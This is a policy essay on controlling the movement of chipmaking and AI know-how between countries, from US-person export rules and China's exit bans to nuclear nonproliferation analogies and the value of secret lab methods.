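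The rule covered plants making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM that met a similar threshold (Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues, 2022, *Prohibited US Person Activities*). The government based the rule on its power to stop Americans from helping others build weapons of mass destruction, since advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. The Bureau expected only five extra licence applications a year under the rule's main provision, compared with 1,600 for the new limits on AI chips.

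The part of the rule about chips covers only people who authorise shipments, deliver items or service them, according to the August 2026 text in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. Some press reports made the rule sound broader. Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory* said that it banned Chinese companies from employing American citizens without a licence, but the regulation lists employment among the forbidden ways to help a weapons programme, not in the part about chips. The rule exempts clerical work, published information and fundamental research. An American engineer who sends an unpublished process recipe to SMIC would probably still need a licence, because software and technical data count as items.

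In October 2023 the Bureau also narrowed the rule so that Americans could keep working for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries, Mondaq reported. An American can now service a machine in a Chinese plant for a Dutch company without breaking this particular rule, but not for a Chinese company.

### Who left, and what happened to output

Companies reacted within days, and some went further than the text required. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, and Naura, the country's top maker of chipmaking equipment, told its American staff to stop developing components and machinery, according to TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who held an American passport, had stepped down just before the announcement. Two people attributed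 his departure to pressure from Washington (Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*).

Evertiq cites an estimate that 16 listed Chinese chip companies had 43 American executives. At AMEC, another large equipment maker, the Americans included the founder, Gerald Yin, and at least six senior managers and engineers. Two American directors left AMEC's board months after the rule, citing personal reasons, as Zhang reported in *Tech war*. Two other Americans later gave up their positions as "core technical personnel", according to Shen's *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*.

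Yin responded to the rule by giving up his American citizenship and staying at AMEC, the company he founded. Its annual report for 2022 listed him as an American citizen, and the one for 2024 listed him as Chinese, according to Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026).

Nobody outside these companies knows how many Americans left in total or how quickly the companies replaced them. AMEC said shortly after the rule came out that its business was "operating as normal" (Cao, *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is 'operating as normal'*), but a listed company has a reason to reassure its shareholders.

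Later accounts of the memory makers show no lasting collapse. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that YMTC had revenue of 47 billion yuan and a profit of 33 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A profit margin of about 71 percent suggests that high memory prices explain much of these results, so the figures are weak evidence of how many chips YMTC made or how good they were. CXMT's progress is better evidence of technical skill. The consultancy TechInsights measured features of 14.8 nanometres on CXMT's fourth-generation memory, and the company says its fifth generation has reached 11.95 nanometres, both without EUV machines.

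Even so, no one can say how much the loss of American staff slowed these companies, because the government restricted people and equipment in the same week, just as American toolmakers pulled out their own service engineers. YMTC might have grown faster with its old staff. The Americans had also worked in China for years before they left, and their colleagues kept what they had learned from them.

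### Know-how that moved with people

The rule also can't cover foreigners working abroad. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* points out that the United States cannot issue a "foreign persons" rule to match the one for its own citizens, so it must persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. The best-known transfers of chipmaking know-how to China came from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

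Liang Mong-song, a senior research executive at Taiwan's TSMC, left in 2009 and later worked for Samsung. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which began mass production at 14 nanometres in 2019 and at 7 nanometres in July 2021. SMIC's progress fits the view that one experienced leader can speed up a whole company, but SMIC also had many other engineers, plenty of state money and a large stock of foreign machines. No court has found that Liang used TSMC's secrets at SMIC.

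The Dutch case is potentially more important, because it concerns EUV machines, which China can't buy. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had been ready since early 2025 and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. Two anonymous people familiar with the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Many of the veterans were Chinese-born and recently retired, and some worked under false names.

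Documents support other parts of the account. Government papers show that from 2019 China offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, now leads a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Neither fact shows that anyone broke the law. Reuters could not determine whether ASML had taken legal action against former employees involved in the project, and retired engineers are free to use their general skills.

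The project is also trying to record tacit knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. The optics are the hardest parts to replace. ASML buys them from the German company Zeiss, and their mirrors take months to make. Hiring from ASML helps less with the optics because much of the know-how is at Zeiss.

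Legal remedies after such a transfer have been weak. ASML won $845 million in 2019 from a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters.

In South Korea the disputes are about memory chips. In February 2025 a Seoul court convicted a former Samsung manager of leaking DRAM technology to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten people over a more advanced Samsung process, alleging that a former employee had copied hundreds of production steps by hand. Even a complete list of steps must be adapted to another plant's machines, which is one reason to also recruit people who know the process. Charges are not proof, and in 2024 an American judge acquitted another Chinese memory maker, Fujian Jinhua, of stealing secrets from the American company Micron.

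### Domestic supply at the end of 2026

SMIC planned to make 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025, after acquiring unused American machines from other Chinese plants. If SMIC had used all those wafers for Ascend 910B chips and 20 percent of the chips had worked, it would have made 800,000 working chips a month. Each of Huawei's larger 910Cs needs two of these chips, and about a quarter of 910Cs failed during packaging, so SMIC's output would have been enough for 300,000 working 910Cs a month, or 3.6 million a year.

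CSIS thought SMIC was unlikely to do this, because Huawei and others also need chips for phones and telecoms equipment. Huawei planned to ship far fewer in 2026, 750,000 of its new Ascend chips. Hindustan Times reports that at the start of December 2026, SMIC's capacity was still limited and growing slowly, and the company could not make the most advanced generations of chips.

Memory is at least as serious a bottleneck. Hindustan Times says only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3, a type of memory South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, is usable. Reuters gives a similarly low figure for the newer HBM3E, and one of its sources said CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. CXMT planned to start limited production before the end of the year despite the waste, because Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough memory elsewhere.

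Prices also point to a compute shortage in China. Advanced memory can cost several times as much through unofficial channels. More directly, Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in 2026.

UBS is optimistic about the longer term and forecasts that domestic companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. This forecast is compatible with a severe shortage of compute, because domestic companies' market share can rise without any increase in their production. For example, if they sold 40 chips for every 60 foreign ones in 2025, and foreign sales then fell to about four while domestic sales stayed the same, the domestic share would be about 90 percent, but China would be getting less than half as many new chips.

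### How much of the gap is know-how?

Better yields alone can't close the gap with the United States. The Institute for Progress estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of American capacity. Suppose that SMIC's yield was still 20 percent and a quarter of the units still failed in packaging. Perfect results at both stages would raise output by a factor of

(1 ÷ 0.20) × (1 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 6.7,

which would bring Huawei to between 7 and 13 percent of American capacity, provided that it could find the memory. A realistic gain is much smaller. When Nvidia moved its large chips to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, about 41.5 percent came out free of defects. Matching that would roughly double SMIC's output. The rest of the gap comes from having fewer wafers and an older generation of chips, and China needs more and better tools to change either.

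A lack of know-how probably explains more of the HBM shortage. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, with three plants that can each make around 100,000 wafers a month, so it knows how to produce ordinary memory at scale with the machines it has. Its HBM yield is less than half of SK Hynix's, which suggests inexperience with a difficult product, though restrictions on equipment also play a part. Matching SK Hynix's yield would give CXMT roughly two to three and a half times as much usable HBM from the same number of wafers. A few dozen experienced engineers from SK Hynix or Samsung could plausibly improve CXMT's yield within a year or two.

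Over a longer period, access to tools depends on know-how, because a country that can't buy a tool needs people who can build one. ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips. China can copy a working design, which should save time. Its government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Mass production would take longer still, so the engineers China recruits from ASML today are unlikely to add much to its compute before the early 2030s.

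## Where would a nonproliferation effort aimed at people have the most leverage?

Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons also had to decide whether to guard the material or the people who knew how to use it. In the 1960s, the United States ran a secret experiment to find out how much of a barrier the required knowledge was.

### How hard was it to design a bomb?

In the spring of 1964, Livermore, a California nuclear weapons laboratory, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which country would get the bomb next. According to the 1967 report by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called,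 Dobson and Pipkorn agreed to work on it half-time. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

They chose an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a ball of plutonium. A uranium design would have been quicker, but they found implosion more challenging and thought it had more potential. After about three person-years of work, they had a design that a machine shop could have built. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, they learned only after their final briefing that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion roughly the size of Hiroshima's.

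The plutonium would have been much harder to get. The laboratory estimated that producing 50 kilograms would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build and employ several hundred people. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes the report as an official admission that bomb design had essentially no secrets left (*Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, 2012). If three young physicists could supply the knowledge, it made sense to guard the material first.

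But the experiment produced only a design, and the physicists were unusually good. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. He also thought that passing on understanding was much harder than passing on blueprints.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) develops this second point, arguing that building a bomb depends on know-how that exists only in people and would have to be reinvented if they died without successors. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the best-known example. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had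 taken to invent it, partly because they had to make plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

Missing know-how usually delays a programme without stopping it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the rotors. The engineers eventually found the cause, after losing a number of machines and probably weeks of work.

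After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped its successor states secure their weapons and nuclear material, and paid weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The feared exodus of scientists to hostile states never happened, but Carrigan notes that the employment programmes made slow progress, so they may not be the reason.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Plutonium keeps for decades, while chips wear out and newer ones supersede them. A state that once obtained enough plutonium for ten bombs can still have ten bombs. In AI, the leader's training compute has been growing fivefold a year. A rival that smuggles in half as much compute as the leader has, and then gets no more, will have

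0.5 ÷ 5² = 0.02,

or 2 percent of the leader's compute, two years later. Chip controls can therefore recover from a leak in a way that controls on plutonium can't, provided that the government keeps enforcing them. They are also harder to enforce, because companies sell AI chips by the million.

Knowledge about bombs was secret by law, so any weapon design the Livermore physicists produced became classified as soon as they wrote it down, even though they used only public sources. AI developers, by contrast, have published many of their most important methods. That strengthens the case for guarding chips first, and it means an effort aimed at people can protect only what remains unpublished.

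AI methods also go out of date quickly. The 1945 bomb design would still work today, but an engineer who knows a lab's best training method may find that competitors have a better one within a year or two.

### Four criteria

How much a government can slow a rival by restraining or recruiting someone depends on how scarce the person's skill is, how long the rival would need to replace them, how much of their knowledge is unpublished, and whether the government can reach them through its laws, visas or money. A very low score on one criterion can cancel high scores on the others. For example, a brilliant engineer who can't leave China offers an outside government almost no leverage.

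The ratings below are rough judgments with China as the rival.

| Group | Scarcity of the skill | Time to replace a person | Unpublished knowledge | Can an outside government reach them? | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most model researchers in China | Low | Months | Little | Rarely | Low |
| Core teams at Chinese labs | High | Perhaps a year or more | Some | Rarely, because of exit controls | Low at present |
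| Staff at leading labs outside China who know unpublished methods | High | Months, if China can rediscover the method | Most of what matters | Yes | High, but short-lived |
| Chip engineers with rare experience | High | Years | A lot, much of it tacit | Partly, through allies | High, but slow to take effect |
| Students and early-career researchers abroad | Low | Months | Little so far | Yes | Low for restraint, higher for recruitment |

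A nonproliferation effort would have the least leverage over the wider pool of model researchers. DeepSeek easily found well over a hundred new contributors, so a government would probably have to hire away thousands of people to cause a shortage.

The core teams look more promising because they are small enough for a foreign company to hire. But DeepSeek finished V4 even though several of its main researchers had left, so losing a few may set a lab back less than their reputations suggest. The Chinese government has also made these researchers much harder to recruit.

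### China's own controls on people

Beijing has tightened its controls on AI talent's foreign travel in steps. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of leaks and poaching (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the rule covers.

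By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). This probably matters because someone who gets permission to attend a conference abroad is less likely to stay there if their family is still in China.

New exit rules, separate from these approvals, took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central authorities can stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The English text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) limits other exit bans in the same article to three years but sets no limit for this one. The authorities must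 normally give written reasons, but they can withhold them if disclosure might harm national security.

Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the rules for Chinese companies, say the authorities need an actual violation to impose an exit ban and can't stop people merely because of their job or employer. Some press coverage had suggested that sensitive knowledge alone was enough. But the lawyers advise particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor, which are the moves a foreign recruiter would want. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), worries that officials define national security so broadly that people could face bans without even the basic protections. China's internet regulator says ordinary travellers have nothing to fear.

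These controls suggest the Chinese government thinks some of its AI researchers would be hard to replace. It was trying to keep these experts in the country in the same year that it restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. But its motives are uncertain. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and state-company executives, and it may be more worried about what researchers would tell an American company than about losing their work.

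### The Manus case

The case of Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users, shows how far Beijing will go. A startup called Butterfly Effect developed Manus and launched it in March 2025. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company became a Singapore business that summer and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company in December for $2 billion.

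The Chinese government began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. In March, its economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and barred them from leaving the country, though they faced no criminal charges (The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*). Beijing blocked the purchase in April. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. In August, Manus announced it would be independent again.

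Manus's founders had already moved their core team abroad, taken American investment and joined an American company, which is what a policy of attracting talent would aim to achieve. Beijing could still undo this because the founders returned when it summoned them and related companies remained registered in China. Other founders may decide to stay, or to leave before they have anything worth investigating. Because Manus was an application company, the case is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat the loss of a team that trains frontier models, though it would probably be stricter.

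### Are secret methods worth more than chips?

People at leading labs outside China are much easier for Western governments to reach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that they were also the most important people to protect. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the labs' unpublished methods could soon be worth as much to China as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. He thought the chip controls raised Chinese labs' compute costs about threefold.

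His estimate comes from the rate at which methods improve, which he put at half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. A lead of *t* years in methods is then worth

10^(0.5*t*)

times as much compute, so a factor of 10 requires a two-year lead and a factor of 100 a four-year lead. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, partly because they had stopped publishing. He also expected ordinary scaling to run out of training data. Labs without the next breakthrough, perhaps in reinforcement learning or synthetic data, would then be stuck even if they had plenty of chips.

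The formula gives a much smaller figure for the leads American labs have actually had. If Chinese methods trail by seven to ten months, as Chinese models have, the secrets are worth a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho later guessed, the factor is 3.8 to 6.8, at least comparable to Aschenbrenner's figure for the chip controls.

Aschenbrenner would probably reply that the lead is short because labs guard their secrets badly. He wrote that researchers gossiped about these secrets at parties, that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and that a Chinese lab could offer any of those people $100 million.

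But a lab can also lose its lead because somebody else has the same idea. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months and published how it had used reinforcement learning, one of the techniques Aschenbrenner had wanted to protect. Nobody has shown publicly how much DeepSeek owed to leaks, to copying or to its own work. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before o1 came out, so its full lead was longer than four months. Still, once a product is on sale, competitors know that it can be built. The Livermore physicists listed the same kind of knowledge as an advantage they had over the scientists who built the first bomb, and restrictions on staff can't take it away.

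Leaks also become much more likely as more people learn a secret. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of passing it on within a year, the probability that it stays secret is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, 50 people will keep it for a year with a probability of 95 percent, and 2,000 people with a probability of only 14 percent. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. He proposes to vet them, monitor them closely and keep the details from everyone else. He says quantitative trading firms keep similar secrets, even though an hour's conversation could give away their advantage.

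Some labs might resist because such measures slow research. Aschenbrenner answers that a country whose labs work at 90 percent of full speed and keep their results is better off than one that loses everything immediately. His numbers support this even for a short lead. A lab working 10 percent more slowly would lose a factor of about 1.26 in efficiency over two years, less than the factor of 2 that seven months of secrecy is worth. This loss keeps growing, however, and would cancel the benefit after about six years. Security measures also don't stop a rival from making the same discoveries independently.

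Governments therefore have real leverage over this group, but it amounts to months of delay. Those months could matter more if AI starts to do most AI research.

### Chip engineers are slower to replace

Chipmaking know-how is harder to pass on than a training method. Nobody can explain in an hour how to build an EUV light source or raise the yield of stacked memory, and China's EUV project needed a whole team of former ASML engineers. One engineer's departure therefore does less damage than one leaked algorithm, and containment can work reasonably well even if a few people leave, provided they aren't a whole team.

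An outside government can reach only some of these engineers, since the 2022 American rule doesn't cover foreigners abroad. Those foreigners' own countries would have to act, and courts are slow. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the order against Liang Mong-song six years after he left TSMC.

Paying engineers may work better than suing them. Offering 100 retiring engineers $700,000 each, to compete with China's signing bonuses, would cost $70 million, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine. The post-Soviet programmes are a precedent for paying people to stay out of a rival's project. But the offer wouldn't dissuade engineers who go to China for patriotic reasons, Beijing could raise its bonuses, and the benefit would be years away.

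### Should governments turn students away?

Nuclear history suggests that training a country's own scientists abroad can matter more than recruiting foreign ones. Carrigan found that successful nuclear programmes almost never hired foreigners for important work, and instead sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites while Western governments worried about Russian scientists leaving.

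A visa ban on Chinese AI students would come too late to have the same effect, because Carrigan's pattern concerns a country's first generation of specialists and China already trains large numbers at home. A similar ban might slow a country that is only beginning to train frontier researchers.

Students are a better target for recruitment. They have few secrets to take with them, and most are not yet important enough to be on Beijing's travel list. The new controls may even increase their number. Bloomberg has reported that ambitious engineers may now have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. A government that wants to recruit them would have to act before anyone knows which will be exceptional.

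### Would engineers follow the compute?

Chip controls could also help recruiters. An unnamed Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times thinks leading Chinese engineers without chips might look for other jobs or leave the country. This is one person's opinion from shortly after the licence rule took effect, and no one has yet measured whether engineers are leaving.

There is a good economic reason to expect it, since researchers get more done where each has more compute. In the earlier example, the rival has as many researchers as the leader but a fifth of the compute, and the two inputs have equal weight. If *F* is the rival's research effort as a share of the leader's, then a researcher who moves from the rival to the leader adds

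(1 ÷ *F*)^(1/σ)

times as much to the leader's research as the rival loses. The factor is about 1.3 if researchers replace compute easily (σ = 2.58), 2.2 if σ is 1, and 9 if they are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5).

If compute is the binding constraint, a researcher who leaves does little damage to the rival but can be very useful to the country they join. A government that recruits Chinese engineers should therefore expect to benefit mostly from their work and relatively little from China's loss.

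The engineers may not get that far, however. The nearest company with more chips is often Chinese, and the researchers known to have left DeepSeek went to firms such as Tencent and ByteDance. Those who want to go abroad face exit controls in China and may be refused entry elsewhere. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* notes that the United States has imposed visa restrictions on Chinese nationals in strategic industries. If these restrictions apply to the engineers whom chip controls encourage to leave, they waste an opportunity that the chip controls created. Some of the engineers could still go to Singapore, Britain or Canada, which would deprive China of their skills without necessarily bringing them to the United States.

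### Attracting people or restraining them

Johnston and Zegart, who favour attracting researchers, also call for more investment in American science education in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025). A country that attracts a researcher gains that person's work whether or not the rival suffers, and it doesn't need to persuade allies to pass new laws. Former Soviet weapons scientists are a precedent, since few seem to have gone to hostile states but many emigrated to the West.

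Efforts to restrain researchers can make it harder to attract them if officials or employers start to treat Chinese-born researchers as suspects. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He spent five years under partial detention, then went to China and led its missile programme. His case shows how damaging such a mistake can be, though not how often one happens. Aschenbrenner's proposals for extreme vetting and less freedom to leave could have a similar effect if labs applied them by nationality. Sharing each secret only with the people who need it would protect it without singling anyone out.

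Recruitment also carries knowledge both ways. A Chinese researcher who joins a leading American lab may learn its unpublished methods and can take them home later. Stanford HAI reports that most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience went back to China, though a sample drawn from DeepSeek misses most of the researchers who stayed in the United States.

Because the methods age so quickly, a delay would remove much of this risk. If Chinese labs trail by seven months, someone who waits a year between leaving an American lab and joining a Chinese one will know little that the Chinese lab hasn't already worked out. The American lab would probably have to pay for the wait, since many leading American labs are in California, which refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements. Even $1 million a person would be cheap compared with the billions that the labs spend on compute. A delay would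 do much less to protect chipmaking know-how, which stays useful for years.
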